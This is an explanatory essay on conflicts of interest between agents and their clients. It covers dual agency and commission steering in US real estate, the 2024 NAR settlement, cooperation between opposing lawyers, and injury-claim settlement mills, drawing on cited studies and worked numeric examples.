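| Herself, with the commission cut to 5% | 2.5% | $7,500 | $500,000 |
| Herself, with the full 6% | 3.0% | $9,000 | $600,000 |

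Deng and colleagues assume that the agent alone decides whether to sell. But Ann has to agree, and she would be unlikely to accept $300,000 if she knew that somebody else was offering $320,000. Offers that never arrive are a greater danger to her. In research presented in 2019, Waller and Li found that a single firm was more likely to represent both sides when the listing had few photographs or comments, or when the listing firm offered outside agents a smaller share of the commission. The likelihood was 54% higher when outside agents were offered 2–2.5% than when they were offered more than 3% on similar homes. Waller and Li suggest that some listing brokers deliberately bring about dual agency.

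Two colleagues at one firm fall somewhere between a single agent and two agents who just know each other. For *Is Dual Agency in Real Estate a Cause for Concern?*, Kadiyali, Prince and Simon (2012) spoke to agents who had worked at several firms. These agents described regular meetings where colleagues compared their listings with their buyers' wishes to look for matches. Kadiyali and colleagues think agents may also trade favours between firms, but can keep this up more easily within one.

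### What dual agency does to prices

In 1984, Hawaii began to require agents to tell both parties in writing when the two agents in a sale worked for the same firm. *The Impact of Dual Agency* (Gardiner, Heisler and colleagues, 2007) compared about 2,000 sales from before the law with about 2,000 from after it. According to Deng and colleagues, the study found that prices in sales within one firm were 8.0% lower before the law and 1.4% lower after it. On a $300,000 home, the loss would fall from $24,000 to $4,200.

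These sales also took about 8.5% less time before the law and 8.1% less after it. If both figures are right, disclosure removed most of the cost to sellers but barely reduced the gain in speed. A firm that knows its own buyers and listings can match them quickly whether or not the clients know about the connection. But a low price may depend on a seller trusting her agent's advice because she doesn't know that the buyer's agent works for the same firm.

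Comparing only Hawaii before and after the law cannot rule out the effects of other changes in its housing market around 1984. The law may also have changed which clients agreed to these sales. If the owners most at risk read the notice and went elsewhere, the average loss would shrink even if agents treated everyone else as before.

Kadiyali and colleagues studied 10,888 sales on Long Island, New York, from 2004 to 2007, and found no overall effect of dual agency on the sale price. They attribute this to two opposing effects that cancel out, one of which may harm sellers and the other buyers. Suppose dual agency makes the seller lose $5,000 to the buyer in half of the sales, and the buyer lose $5,000 to the seller in the other half. The average price would not change, even though one client lost money in every sale. Kadiyali and colleagues nevertheless found little evidence that a ban would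 make people better off.

The Long Island records have a flaw that is common in this research. They name the buyer's agent but don't show whom that agent was legally bound to serve. Under an arrangement called subagency, the agent who shows Bill around legally works for Ann. Kadiyali and colleagues cite earlier research by Curran and Schrag, who found that prices fell when state laws made clear that buyers' agents owed their loyalty to buyers. So an agent's legal loyalty does seem to affect the price.

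Sales in Quebec also show that either side can be harmed. Kryzanowski and colleagues studied the ratio of the final price to the last asking price in Quebec sales. Sellers did worse on average when both agents came from the same office or firm. But buyers paid more when their agent was unusually busy or had a large share of the market, and this effect was stronger in same-office sales. The extra cost was small, at $231 to $489 for an increase of one standard deviation in the agent's prominence. Kryzanowski and colleagues think prominent agents are better at judging what both sides will accept and at persuading their clients.

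The state of the market can distort these comparisons. Deng and colleagues studied sales in Hampton Roads, Virginia, from 1993 to 2013 and found that sales within one firm become more common when the market weakens, because outside buyers are scarce then. Prices are also lower in a weak market, so unless a study controls for market conditions, its estimate of dual agency's effect on prices will include part of the market's effect.

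Estimates from companies in the business need particular care. In 2012 the brokerage Redfin compared sales in 22 markets (Inman, 2012). Homes sold for 95.6% of the list price when one agent represented both sides (dual agency) and 97.2% when each side had its own, a difference of $4,800 on a house listed at $300,000. But the share of sales with a single agent ranged from 5.2% in Travis County, Texas, to 59.2% in Baltimore County, Maryland. If sellers in Baltimore County were getting less of their asking price for other reasons, pooling the two places would make dual agency look worse than it is. The list prices may also have been too high or too low to begin with.

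In May 2026, the home-listing company Zillow estimated that sellers had lost $1.49 billion over three years in sales where one agent represented both sides (Georgia CEO, *Selling with One Agent on Both Sides Cost Home Sellers $1.49 Billion*, 2026). That is about $2,165 a home, or 0.7% of the price of a $300,000 house. If the agent cut the commission by one percentage point, the seller of that house would save $3,000, which is more than the estimated loss. The Consumer Federation of America noted in 2021 that nobody had researched how common such reductions are.

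Zillow also has a commercial interest in the subject, because its website is more useful when sellers advertise openly. In the same announcement, Zillow attacked private listings, which its chief economist called a "velvet rope system". The $2,165 estimate may still be right, and it is small compared with Redfin's figure, but it is weaker evidence than a study whose method other researchers can examine.

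### Buyers who end up in the wrong house

Prices can't show whether Bill bought the house that suited him best. Han and Hong (2014) tried to find out whether buyers like him do, in *In-House Transactions in the Real Estate Brokerage Industry*. About 20% of home sales in North America are in-house, with one brokerage representing both sides. Some of these are good matches, because a firm with many listings may well have the right home for its own buyer. In other cases the buyer's agent may show the firm's listings first, or take the buyer to a few unappealing homes from other firms to make the firm's own look better.

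Han and Hong compared two kinds of brokerage, using about a third of the sales in one large metropolitan area's shared database from 2001 to 2009. Traditional firms take a cut of every commission, so they earn more when their agents handle both sides of a sale and have a reason to pay bonuses for selling in-house. At other firms, such as RE/MAX, agents keep the whole commission, so the firm has less reason to offer a bonus. Buyers' agents at traditional firms were more likely to sell their own firm's listings, especially when the listing agent offered them a low commission.

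That difference became much smaller after a new law during the period required agents to explain dual agency to their clients in writing. The law gave clients a reason to question their agents' suggestions, but it should not have changed how well a firm's listings suited its buyers, so better listings at traditional firms probably don't explain all of the difference.

To estimate how many in-house sales were good matches, Han and Hong inferred buyers' tastes from the homes they bought, then estimated how much each buyer would have valued homes listed by the agent's firm and by other firms. If a buyer seemed likely to prefer another firm's listing but bought in-house, something must have made that listing harder to find or choose. They used the commission arrangements and the change in the law to work out how much of that difficulty the agent caused. They estimated that buyers' own preferences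 explained 64.3% of in-house sales, and agents' promotion probably explained the rest. If the same split applied across North America, agents' promotion would probably explain about 7% of all home sales.

The 64.3% estimate is much less certain than its precision suggests. Nobody can observe how happy a buyer would have been in a house he didn't buy, and a preference missing from the data (for living near a sister, say) could be mistaken for pressure from an agent. Han and Hong describe their method as a workable approach to the problem, not a complete solution. The change after the law is firmer evidence that some promotion took place, though it can't show how much.

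A poor match of this kind can be a joint loss, and it can happen without the two agents trading favours. The firm they both work for pays Bill's agent the bonus, so he doesn't need to expect anything in return from the colleague who listed the house.

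## Commission rates and agents who avoid discounters

A buyer's agent might favour some houses over others because of a bonus from the firm or because of the commission. Until August 2024, American home sellers normally set the pay of the buyer's agent, who could see the figure before choosing which houses to show. Steering is when an agent guides clients away from homes whose sellers offer the agent a low commission. Sellers who see this learn that offering less than the usual rate is risky.

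### How sellers came to pay the other side's agent

Kim (2025), in *The Equilibrium Impacts of Broker Incentives in the Real Estate Market*, traces the custom of splitting commissions equally to a 1913 code of ethics, under which brokers were to give half the regular commission to any fellow member who produced a buyer. Kim notes that an equal split can seem fair to brokers who deal with each other repeatedly and may be on either side of the next sale.

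In 1996 the National Association of Realtors (NAR), the main American trade association for agents, made it compulsory to offer a commission to the buyer's agent. According to a pretrial order from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri (2022), anyone who advertised a home on a NAR-affiliated Multiple Listing Service had to state a commission for whichever agent brought the buyer, regardless of that agent's hours or services.

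NAR did not fix the rate, and a seller could offer as little as $1. But Barry, Fried and Hatfield (2025) report in *Et Tu, Agent?* that in most American markets more than 99% of sellers offered at least 2%. On a $300,000 house, Ann would pay $6,000 or more to the side bargaining against her. Bill had little reason to look for a cheaper agent, since he didn't pay his agent directly. Going without an agent often saved nothing either, because the seller's contract committed her to the full commission anyway.

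Total commissions stayed at around 5–6% even though it is easy to become an agent. *Higher interest rates transform housing market, Texas real estate workforce* (Dodini, Kenney and colleagues) counts about 210,000 licences in Texas in November 2025, equal to 1.1% of the population aged 18 to 64. Active agents there were closing only about one sale a quarter by the end of 2022, and one would expect people with so little work to compete on price. The internet also let buyers find houses themselves, and commissions for stockbrokers and travel agents fell sharply over the same period.

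In a Federal Reserve note, *Commissions and Omissions*, Banerjee and Paciorek (2025) found that the average commission offered to buyers' agents fell from about 3% in the late 1990s to about 2.7% in 2023. They calculate that rising house prices could explain more than half of this decline. Inflation-adjusted prices almost doubled, so an agent paid 2.7% would still earn nearly 80% more per house than an agent paid 3% did in the 1990s.

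### Refusing to work with a discounter

A broker usually needs another broker to complete a sale. Hatfield, Kominers and Lowery (2019), in *Collusion in Brokered Markets*, which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2025, show how this could keep prices high. In their model, brokers play the same game over and over, and each round has four steps:

1. Every broker publicly posts one price for buyers and one for sellers.
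2. Buyers and sellers choose their brokers. No broker has room for more than a limited share of them.
3. Each broker invites others to bring buyers to its listings, and offers them a fee for doing so.
4. The other brokers accept or refuse.

Each buyer has exactly one house that suits him. He can buy it only if his broker and the seller's broker have agreed to work together.

If one broker cuts its prices and the others refuse to work with it, the discounter's clients can trade only with each other. Suppose a sale is worth $60,000 to the buyer and seller together, before fees, and no broker can represent more than a sixth of the sellers. A buyer who joins the discounter then has at most a one-in-six chance that it represents the seller of the right house. Even if the discounter charges nothing, joining it creates an average gain of at most $10,000. The other brokers can therefore keep their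 clients by leaving them about $10,000 of the gain from each sale and taking the remaining $50,000 in fees.

In general, as the number of brokers grows, the most they can charge the two clients together approaches

(1 − k)(B + S),

where B and S are what a sale is worth to the buyer and the seller, and k is the largest share of sellers that one broker can represent. The number of brokers does not appear in the formula, so a town with a thousand brokers could have fees almost as high as a town with fifty.

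In the model, brokers turn away paying business to punish a discounter because of what they all expect to happen next. If all the others shun the discounter, they go on to earn high fees in later rounds, but if any of them deals with the discounter, every broker's prices fall to cost. A broker who values the next round at least half as much as the present one therefore prefers to refuse. Ann's negotiator also weighed a gain today against goodwill later, but here the reward comes from the brokers as a group.

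Price-fixing usually gets harder as the number of firms rises, because each firm has a smaller share of the joint profits to protect and more customers to gain by undercutting. A broker with 1% of the clients also has only a small share of future fees to lose, but gives up very few sales by shunning one discounter. The temptation to deal with the discounter therefore shrinks along with the reward for shunning it.

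Brokers can shut out a discounter without meeting or promising each other anything. Each needs only to see the discounter's price and expect the others to refuse to work with the discounter. Their refusal hurts the discounter by cutting its clients off from most of the market. If Ann hires a discounter, Bill's agent may never show him her house, so she may lose a buyer and he may lose a house he would have bought. Clients of the other brokers also lose, because they pay higher fees.

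Hatfield and colleagues prove that high fees can last, but the same game also has an equilibrium in which brokers compete prices down to cost. Steering may also be one-sided self-dealing, so it doesn't by itself show that brokers are punishing anyone. Suppose Ann offers the buyer's side 2% on her $300,000 house, and the seller of a similar house at the same price offers 3%. Bill's agent and her firm earn $3,000 less if he buys Ann's, so she has a reason to avoid it even if she never expects to see Ann's agent again.

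A better test would use brokers who charge sellers little for their own work but offer buyers' agents the full 3%. Buyers' agents would lose nothing by showing those houses, so if they still stayed away, punishment would be a more likely explanation. The existing evidence of punishment consists mostly of complaints. When the Federal Trade Commission investigated the industry in the 1970s, people in the trade described harassment and retaliation against agents who charged less than the customary rate. According to Barry and colleagues, the commission took little action on steering because it lacked strong enough evidence.

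Hatfield and colleagues also use the model to predict that brokers can sustain higher fees in states that ban agents from rebating part of their commission to buyers. Banerjee and Paciorek found no significant effect of these bans on the rates that sellers offered, but they could not observe rebates, so buyers in states with a ban may still have paid more overall.

### What happens to homes that offer less

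Nobody records which houses an agent leaves out of an email to a client, so Barry and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in page views on Redfin's home-listing website. Buyers' agents often send clients new listings, and the clients then look them up online. If agents leave out homes with low commissions, those homes should get fewer page views.

A proposed settlement between NAR and the Department of Justice in 2020 had allowed such websites to display the commission on each home. This let the researchers compare 264,139 listings in more than thirty large markets with the going rate in each market. The figures below are relative to homes that offered the going rate. They come from the article and from Texas McCombs' *Lowering Commissions Can Slow Home Sales*, a summary from Hatfield's university.

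| Offer to the buyer's agent | Page views | Time to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat below the going rate | 4% fewer | 15–17% longer |
| Lowest group, below 2% | 8% fewer | 33% longer |

Barry and colleagues also estimate that in a typical market, homes in the lowest-commission group were 75% more likely to go unsold than homes offering the going rate. For example, if 4 in 100 homes offering the going rate failed to sell, 7 in 100 in the lowest-commission group would fail to sell.

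Sellers who offer low commissions may be unusual in other ways, such as asking too much for the house or hiring a worse agent. Barry and colleagues controlled for the home's asking price, location, size and age and for characteristics of the listing agent, and the differences remained. The effects also grew as the commission fell further below the going rate. Sellers' patience alone wouldn't explain why fewer people looked at these listings, though it might explain why a seller would offer a low commission and wait longer for a sale.

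The study also uses evidence from outside its main data. Surveys show that buyers rely on agents to help them find homes, which gives agents the opportunity to steer them. Some agent training materials, consumer investigations and recorded phone calls suggest that agents do steer buyers, and on some of the calls agents refuse to show homes with low commissions.

An 8% fall in page views still seems small next to a 33% longer wait to sell. Agents may talk clients out of a house after the clients have seen it online, and page views would not capture that steering. But steering may explain only part of the delay, because these sellers may also be harder to deal with in ways that the data don't record. The page views are therefore stronger evidence that steering happens than the sale times are of how much it delays sales.

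Two of the researchers had prior connections to the subject. Fried had worked as a data scientist at REX, a discount brokerage from which some of the recorded calls came. Hatfield had helped develop the theory of brokers who shun discounters. The article discloses Fried's former job. The data and code are public, so sceptics can check the calculations.

Industry groups deny that agents steer clients because of commissions. They argue that agents have a legal duty to put clients first, that agents who steered would lose repeat business and referrals, and that buyers can see every house online. A client who doesn't know which houses the agent left out will find it hard to enforce that duty, and may happily recommend the agent to others. The argument about websites is stronger, but if buyers were finding houses without their agents' help, the commission should have made no difference to page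 views on Redfin.

Earlier work in Massachusetts supports the finding on sales. Barwick, Pathak and Wong studied 653,475 listings in the east of the state from 1998 to 2011. Homes offering a commission below 2.5% were 5% less likely to sell and took 12% longer to do so, according to *Real estate agents may be colluding to rip you off* (Matthews, 2015, *Fortune*). Far fewer people used property websites in those years, so agents probably had more control over what buyers saw.

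Kim used sales in Riverside, California, from 2009 to 2015 to estimate how much of the commission exists because sellers fear steering. In his model, offering the buyer's agent one percentage point less reduces the chance of a sale within three months by 7%. The average commission on each side was 2.7%, which Kim divides into 1.0% for the broker's costs and a markup of 1.7%. He attributes 45% of the markup to the threat of steering, or about $2,300 for each side's broker on a $300,000 house.

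He then simulated a market in which buyers and sellers each pay their own broker, and total commissions fell by 53%. The simulation assumes that buyers would become as sensitive to commissions as sellers are, which may be optimistic because buyers have never had to ask what an agent costs. Sellers in a hurry would gain least, because they could no longer offer buyers' agents extra money for a quick sale.

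Economists disagree about how lower commissions would affect house prices. Kim expects sellers to pass some of their savings on to buyers. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2024), in *NAR Settlement, House Prices, and Consumer Welfare*, expect prices to rise, because a home is worth more to a buyer who will pay a lower commission when reselling it. Grochulski and Wang (2024), in *Real Estate Commissions and Homebuying*, estimate that commissions based on cost could make society better off by nearly $40 billion a year, partly because buyers would search more efficiently. Their figure, like Kim's, comes from a model and depends on how buyers and agents would behave under rules that few people in the United States have experienced.

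### The Missouri verdict and the new rules

In 2019, home sellers in Missouri sued NAR and several large brokerage companies under antitrust law over the rule that made sellers offer a commission to the buyer's agent. In December 2022 the court refused to decide the case without a trial. Its order quotes a training video in which the chief executive of HomeServices of America said, "The only way you can eliminate all competition is to include them." The remark could describe a cartel, or it could just be clumsy praise for cooperation. Listing databases, for example, do help clients by putting most homes in one place.

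The jury found for the sellers in the autumn of 2023 and awarded them $1.8 billion, which antitrust law could have tripled. NAR agreed in March 2024 to pay $418 million to settle this and similar cases, and settlements across the industry came to more than $1 billion. NAR also changed its rules from 17 August 2024:

- Agents may no longer advertise an offer to buyers' agents on a Multiple Listing Service.
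- Sellers no longer have to pay the buyer's agent.
- Buyers must sign an agreement with their agent that states what the agent will earn.

The sellers challenged a written rule in court. The brokers in Hatfield and colleagues' model rely instead on shared expectations about whom to work with, which could survive the settlement. A critic of the lawsuit points out in Econlib that a seller can still pay the buyer's agent, and that agents can find out how much by phone or text. Kim adds that a buyer's agent can still show only the homes of sellers who are willing to pay.

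Earlier evidence also suggested that written agreements with buyers would do little. Banerjee and Paciorek identified 15 states that had introduced them between 1993 and 2016, and found no significant effect on commission rates. They think local norms matter, because anyone who departs from the norm alone may end up worse off. In the New York area, about half of the listings in 2022 offered exactly 2%, while 3% was the most common rate nationally. Agents' services are unlikely to differ so neatly from city to city. A shared habit could produce this pattern, but so could punishment of anyone who goes below the local rate.

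### Commissions since August 2024

The most careful study of the settlement so far is *The Economic Effects of the 2024 NAR Settlement*, by two economists at Rice University (Duarte and Zhang, 2024). They registered the study with the American Economic Association around the time the rules changed, and planned to survey about 2,000 agents before the change and 3,000 after it, using states that already required agreements with buyers as a comparison. They expected the sample to detect a change in commission rates of about 0.05 percentage points, or roughly $160 on a $300,000 house.

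*More Unrepresented Buyers, More Experienced Agents* (Burdick, 2025) reports little change in commissions. Figures from the brokerage Compass also implied a fairly steady average of about 2.6% per side. The number of buyers without an agent rose by about 1.7%, and discount brokers did not gain business. Agents with more experience gained market share, which suggests some clients began to choose more carefully even though they didn't pay less.

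Comparing states in this way mainly measures the effect of the new agreements with buyers, because the ban on advertising commissions began everywhere on the same day and its effects would largely cancel out. But a big national fall in commissions would have shown up in the Compass figures, and it didn't.

Later surveys agree, though they are small and rely on impressions. For Consumer Federation of America's *Escalating Housing Costs, Hidden Listings* (2026), researchers asked 223 housing counsellors in 37 states about the market in July and August 2025. The counsellors reported no significant fall in commissions (Real Estate News, 2026). About two-thirds of 213 agents said the same in early 2026 (Inman, 2026). Real Estate News' earlier report, *After a year of NAR’s new rules, commissions are … up?* (2025), found that buyers' agents were earning slightly higher rates than before and that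 sellers mostly still paid them.

It is much less clear whether steering has declined. Barry and colleagues could measure it because Redfin displayed the commission on every listing, but the new rules ended the practice that supplied those figures. In one survey covered by RISMedia, 35% of agents said they would not work with sellers who refused to contribute anything towards the buyer's agent's pay. That is a strikingly large share to admit this, though agents may act differently when a sale is at stake.

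Some of those agents may now be acting in their clients' interest. Suppose Bill has agreed that his agent will earn 2.5%, and Ann offers to pay only 1%. Bill would owe the other 1.5% himself, which is $4,500 on a $300,000 house, and he may not have the cash. His agent earns 2.5% either way. She is doing her job if she leaves Ann's house off the list because Bill has told her he can't pay the difference. But if she never asks him, he may miss a house priced low enough to make up for it.

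## Opposing lawyers who meet again in ordinary civil suits

Opposing lawyers in the same city may face each other as often as real estate agents do, but it is much harder to find out how their clients fare. Most lawsuits end in a settlement, and the parties usually keep the amount confidential. A researcher can look up how long a suit lasted, but can rarely tell whether the plaintiff got a good deal. New York City is an exception, because lawyers there must report what their injury clients received.

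### Choosing a lawyer as a promise

Gilson and Mnookin make the best case that clients gain when their lawyers expect to meet again. In their example of a $100 dispute, Able and Baker both hide information and get $35 each, but they would have got $50 each if both had been open. A contract to be open wouldn't help much, because a judge who hasn't seen the files can't tell a fair objection from stalling. Having many separate exchanges of information in a lawsuit doesn't help either. Both sides can see roughly when the case will end, and neither has a reason to be open in the last exchange. Knowing that, they have no reason to be open in the one before it, and so on back to the start.

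Gilson and Mnookin's solution is for the clients to choose lawyers first. Some lawyers have a reputation for being open with the other side, while others, whom they call gladiators, fight over everything. The choice has three steps:

1. Able and Baker each hire a lawyer, and each sees whom the other has hired.
2. If one of them has hired a cooperative lawyer and the other a gladiator, the first can switch at no cost.
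3. The lawsuit begins, and nobody can change lawyers any more.

Able now risks nothing by starting with a cooperative lawyer. If Baker does the same, each gets $50. If Baker hires a gladiator, Able switches to one too, and each gets $35, the same as if Able had hired a gladiator from the start. This rules out the outcome in which one client gets $70 by exploiting an open opponent, who gets $15.

Real lawsuits come fairly close to these rules. The plaintiff's lawyer signs the complaint, and the defendant needs a lawyer to answer it, so each side soon learns who the other side's lawyer is. Changing lawyers is cheap at that stage but gets more expensive as the case goes on, because the client has to pay the new lawyer to learn what the old one already knew.

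The lawyer's reputation must also be worth more to her than anything her client could offer to make her betray it. Once both sides have cooperative lawyers, Able would gain $20 if his lawyer started hiding information, so he would pay her up to $20 to do it. In a dispute over $1 million with the same proportions, he would pay up to $200,000. Gilson and Mnookin think a lawyer who practises alone may give in to a client who provides much of her income. A large firm with many clients can resist more easily, but not if it pays its lawyers by the hours they bill, because a single client may still matter a great deal to the lawyer in charge of the case.

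A lawyer who turns hostile loses her reputation only if somebody notices. The opposing lawyer does not have to prove the hostility in court, but only to recognise it and tell colleagues. Able therefore relies on his own lawyer to detect misconduct by Baker's lawyer. If the two lawyers tacitly agree to prolong the case and share in the fees, neither will report the other. In a footnote, Gilson and Mnookin credit Schelling with spotting a similar problem at the hiring stage. If Able's cooperative lawyer tells him that Baker has hired a gladiator, Able will replace her, so she has a reason not to tell him.

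### Divorce lawyers and debtors

Mnookin discussed these ideas with 20 family lawyers in California, and the researchers then interviewed five members of the American Academy of Matrimonial Lawyers in depth. All five knew each other and largely agreed about which colleagues were cooperative and which were gladiators. The cooperative ones earned over half their income from cases against other members of the Academy. They usually exchanged documents informally, and several turned away clients who wanted a fight. One said that in a case against a well-known gladiator, "you're going to court and it's going to be big bucks".

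Gilson and Mnookin call this evidence only suggestive. It shows that lawyers can have the kind of reputation Gilson and Mnookin's theory depends on, and that some clients choose lawyers by style. But the people interviewed were lawyers, who enjoy dealing with pleasant colleagues, and not the divorced couples. A wife whose lawyer accepts the husband's financial records without a formal demand saves money if the records are complete, but she may lose far more than she saved if he has left out a bank account.

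The theory also predicts where cooperation will break down. Divorce practice seemed more hostile in New York and Los Angeles than in San Francisco, which Gilson and Mnookin attributed partly to the larger number of lawyers there, who meet any one colleague less often. Misunderstandings can also end cooperation. Most lawyers say they cooperate until the other side stops, so if one mistakes a routine objection for a hostile act and retaliates, the other may retaliate in turn, and this can continue for the rest of the case.

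In some suits there is nothing to gain from cooperating. During the late 1970s, New York defendants who owed money paid at most 6% interest before judgment, while market rates ran from 10.5% to 21.5%. At a market rate of 16%, a defendant who owed $1 million could make $100,000 a year by delaying. That would pay for a lot of hostile lawyering, so a lawyer who was difficult would be serving her client well.

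### Lawyers as "agents of the devil"

Hiring a lawyer may itself be a hostile move. In *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013) ask whether people in a dispute hire lawyers to exploit the other side or to avoid being exploited. If they do, both sides would be better off if neither hired a lawyer, but neither wants to risk being the only one without.

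An early version, which Gilson and Mnookin discuss, used arbitration cases between New Jersey employers and the unions of public safety workers, mainly police officers. The parties could represent themselves, and employers did so in more than two-thirds of the cases and unions in more than a third. The results were roughly consistent with a prisoner's dilemma. Gilson and Mnookin also cite Block and Stieber's study of dismissed employees, in which awards did not differ between cases where both sides had lawyers and cases where neither did. If opposing lawyers offset each other's effect, both clients have paid legal fees without changing the result.

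Gilson and Mnookin reply that their theory concerns suits in which both sides need a lawyer anyway. They also doubt that such a dilemma would last, because if the parties had to announce early whether they had hired a lawyer, each could start without one and hire one only if the other side did. The equal awards are also inconclusive, since people may tend to hire lawyers for harder cases.

If Ashenfelter and colleagues are right, hiring lawyers can leave both clients worse off even when the lawyers are completely loyal, don't know each other and don't expect to meet again. Evidence that both clients would have done better without lawyers is therefore not evidence that the lawyers colluded.

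### Eighty-six law students

Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, tested the favourable theory on Harvard Law School students, who played for real money. Each student picked a "lawyer" to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against another student's lawyer. The choices were a cooperative lawyer, a gladiator, or a third lawyer who would play whatever mixture of moves the student specified. Two cooperative lawyers earned their clients $5 each, and two gladiators $3 each. When a gladiator met a cooperative lawyer, the gladiator's client got $7 and the other client $1.

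Forty students had to keep their first choice of lawyer. Another 46 could switch if they had picked a cooperative lawyer and their opponent had not.

| | No switching | Switching allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Students who chose a cooperative lawyer | 17.5% | 76.1% |
| Moves that were cooperative | 39.0% | 80.4% |

The percentages in the second column appear to describe first choices. Nine of the 35 students who picked a cooperative lawyer were matched with someone who hadn't, and all nine switched, six to a gladiator and three to a mixture. That left 26 of the 46 students, or 57%, with a cooperative lawyer. By the same arithmetic, about 64% of the moves in the final games were cooperative, which is lower than 80% but still far above 39%.

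Croson and Mnookin acknowledge that the right to switch could have backfired. Suppose three of five players start with a cooperative lawyer and two start with a gladiator. If every player meets every other, three of the ten pairs have two cooperative lawyers, six have one of each, and one has two gladiators. If the cooperative players in the six mixed pairs then switch to gladiators, seven of the ten pairs have two gladiators. The right to switch only helps if it persuades many more people to try a cooperative lawyer first, as it did at Harvard.

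The lawyers in this experiment were sets of instructions. They earned no fees, had no friends on the other side and could not break their word. The students also knew exactly how each lawyer would behave and how much each outcome would pay. The experiment therefore supports the claim that clients would choose dependable cooperative lawyers if they could find them. It did not test whether real lawyers remain dependable, or whether lawyers who cooperate with each other do so at their clients' expense.

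### Two thousand suits in Pennsylvania

In *Does Repeat Play Elicit Cooperation?* (2002), Johnston and Waldfogel studied about 2,000 civil cases filed in the federal court for eastern Pennsylvania in 1994. Very few pairs of opposing parties met in court often, but their lawyers frequently did. Cases ended sooner and were more likely to settle when the two lawyers faced each other repeatedly in the data. Johnston and Waldfogel accounted for how fast each lawyer generally worked, so the result doesn't just reflect busy lawyers who rush every case.

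Lawyers who meet often may specialise in the same kind of suit, and some kinds settle more easily than others. Still, if familiar lawyers commonly conspired to run up fees, their cases should have taken longer. Familiarity did not usually make lawyers in Pennsylvania fight harder, though it might have that effect on some, for instance those who want to convince a client that they won't favour an old friend.

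A fast settlement can be good or bad for the plaintiff. In a hypothetical case, both sides pay their lawyers by the hour, and lawyers who know each other settle in six months instead of two years.

| | Settlement | Fees on each side | Plaintiff keeps | Defendant spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, two years | $100,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 | $130,000 |
| Familiar lawyers, six months | $90,000 | $10,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
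| Familiar lawyers, six months | $70,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |

With a settlement of $90,000, both clients are better off than they would have been if their lawyers were strangers, even though the plaintiff receives less before fees. With a settlement of $70,000, the plaintiff is $10,000 worse off and the defendant gains $50,000. In both cases, the court's records would show only a suit that settled after six months. Johnston and Waldfogel's result is good evidence that lawyers who know each other save time, which usually saves their clients money. But it doesn't establish how the two sides share the savings, or whether one side ends up worse off than it would have been with lawyers who were strangers.

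Each lawyer in the example also gives up $20,000 in fees by settling early, so higher fees can't be her reason for doing it. When a lawyer works for a share of the settlement instead, ending the case quickly saves her time but doesn't save her client any hourly fees.

### Firms that settle nearly everything

American injury lawyers usually work for a contingent fee, taking a share of whatever the client recovers and nothing if the client loses. A common share is one third, so the lawyer earns more than twenty times as much from each additional dollar as a typical real estate agent does. One might expect this to make her fight hard for the client.

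Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, has studied firms where this doesn't seem to happen, which she calls settlement mills in *Run-of-the-Mill Justice* (2009). They advertise heavily, take on many small injury claims, mostly from car accidents, and settle them with hardly any lawsuits. McConnell (2010), who blogs about drug and medical-device litigation, lists the characteristics Engstrom describes, including little screening of cases, little contact between lawyer and client, quotas or rewards for settling, and settlements that usually come within two to eight months of the accident.

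Engstrom (2011), in *Sunlight and Settlement Mills*, examined two settlement mills in detail, one in Texas and one in California. She used interviews and records from disciplinary and malpractice proceedings, and spoke to 32 more current and former employees of settlement mills. A third firm, in Louisiana, reportedly settled some 30,000 claims in fifteen years, or about 2,000 a year, so its staff must have dealt with the same insurance companies repeatedly.

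Staff at these firms rarely investigate the facts and often price a claim by formula, using going rates that only very roughly match the seriousness of the injury. Paralegals and other non-lawyers often conduct the negotiations, according to a review of Engstrom's work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. An employee with a quota has even less reason than the lawyer to hold out on a difficult claim, because a $5,000 settlement counts as much towards the quota as a $50,000 one.

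Suppose an insurer and a law firm settle all neck injuries at about $10,000. Out of ten clients, nine have minor injuries that would bring $7,000 each if negotiated individually, and one has lasting damage that would bring $60,000. At the going rate, the nine gain $3,000 each before fees and the tenth loses $50,000. The insurer pays $100,000 instead of $123,000. The firm's one-third share is about $7,700 lower, but its staff avoid ten separate negotiations.

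Engstrom believes a milder version of this happens. She thinks clients with minor injuries or doubtful claims do reasonably well, since they get a fairly certain payment quickly, but that clients with serious injuries and good claims are "almost undoubtedly" short-changed. She credits settlement mills with reaching people who might otherwise get nothing and with keeping cases out of crowded courts, though she suspects they make fraud worse.

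Engstrom warns that her sources were not a random sample, that their memories may be faulty or biased, and that they sometimes contradicted each other. Her evidence on how the firms operate is fairly strong, because former employees and official records describe similar routines. Her evidence on clients' losses is weaker. Measuring them would require comparing what similar clients recovered through settlement mills and through conventional firms.

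### A quick settlement, by the hour

A lawyer who gets a third of the recovery can still do best by settling for a low amount. Suppose Carla breaks her hip in a car accident. The insurer will pay $30,000 now, and settling would take her lawyer ten hours. Suing would take the lawyer 100 hours and $6,000 in expert fees and other expenses, and would bring in $90,000 on average, allowing for the chance of losing. The lawyer takes a third of what remains after expenses.

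| | Settle now | Sue |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery after expenses | $30,000 | $84,000 |
| Carla keeps | $20,000 | $56,000 |
| Lawyer's fee | $10,000 | $28,000 |
| Lawyer's hours | 10 | 100 |
| Fee per hour | $1,000 | $280 |

The extra 90 hours would earn the lawyer another $18,000, or $200 an hour. A lawyer with no other work should sue. But if television advertisements bring her a steady supply of small claims, each worth a $4,000 fee for five hours' work, she can earn $72,000 in the same 90 hours. Suing for Carla would cost the lawyer $54,000, so she advises Carla to accept the offer, and Carla ends up $36,000 worse off.

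Giving the lawyer a bigger share would not solve this. To make up for the small claims, the lawyer would need $82,000 of the $84,000, leaving Carla with $2,000. Carla needs a different lawyer, one who would earn less from other work and would probably charge the same third. Engstrom finds that settlement mills charge percentages at least as high as conventional lawyers do, so Carla can't tell from the fee that she is buying a different service.

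The lawyer could also refer the case to a lawyer who takes cases to trial. If she received a third of the trial lawyer's $28,000 fee, she would make $9,333 for very little work, which is nearly as good for her as settling, and Carla would keep her $56,000. Self-interest might therefore lead a settlement mill to refer its serious cases to trial lawyers, if fee-sharing rules allow it. But staff who rarely meet clients or investigate facts may not notice that Carla's case is serious.

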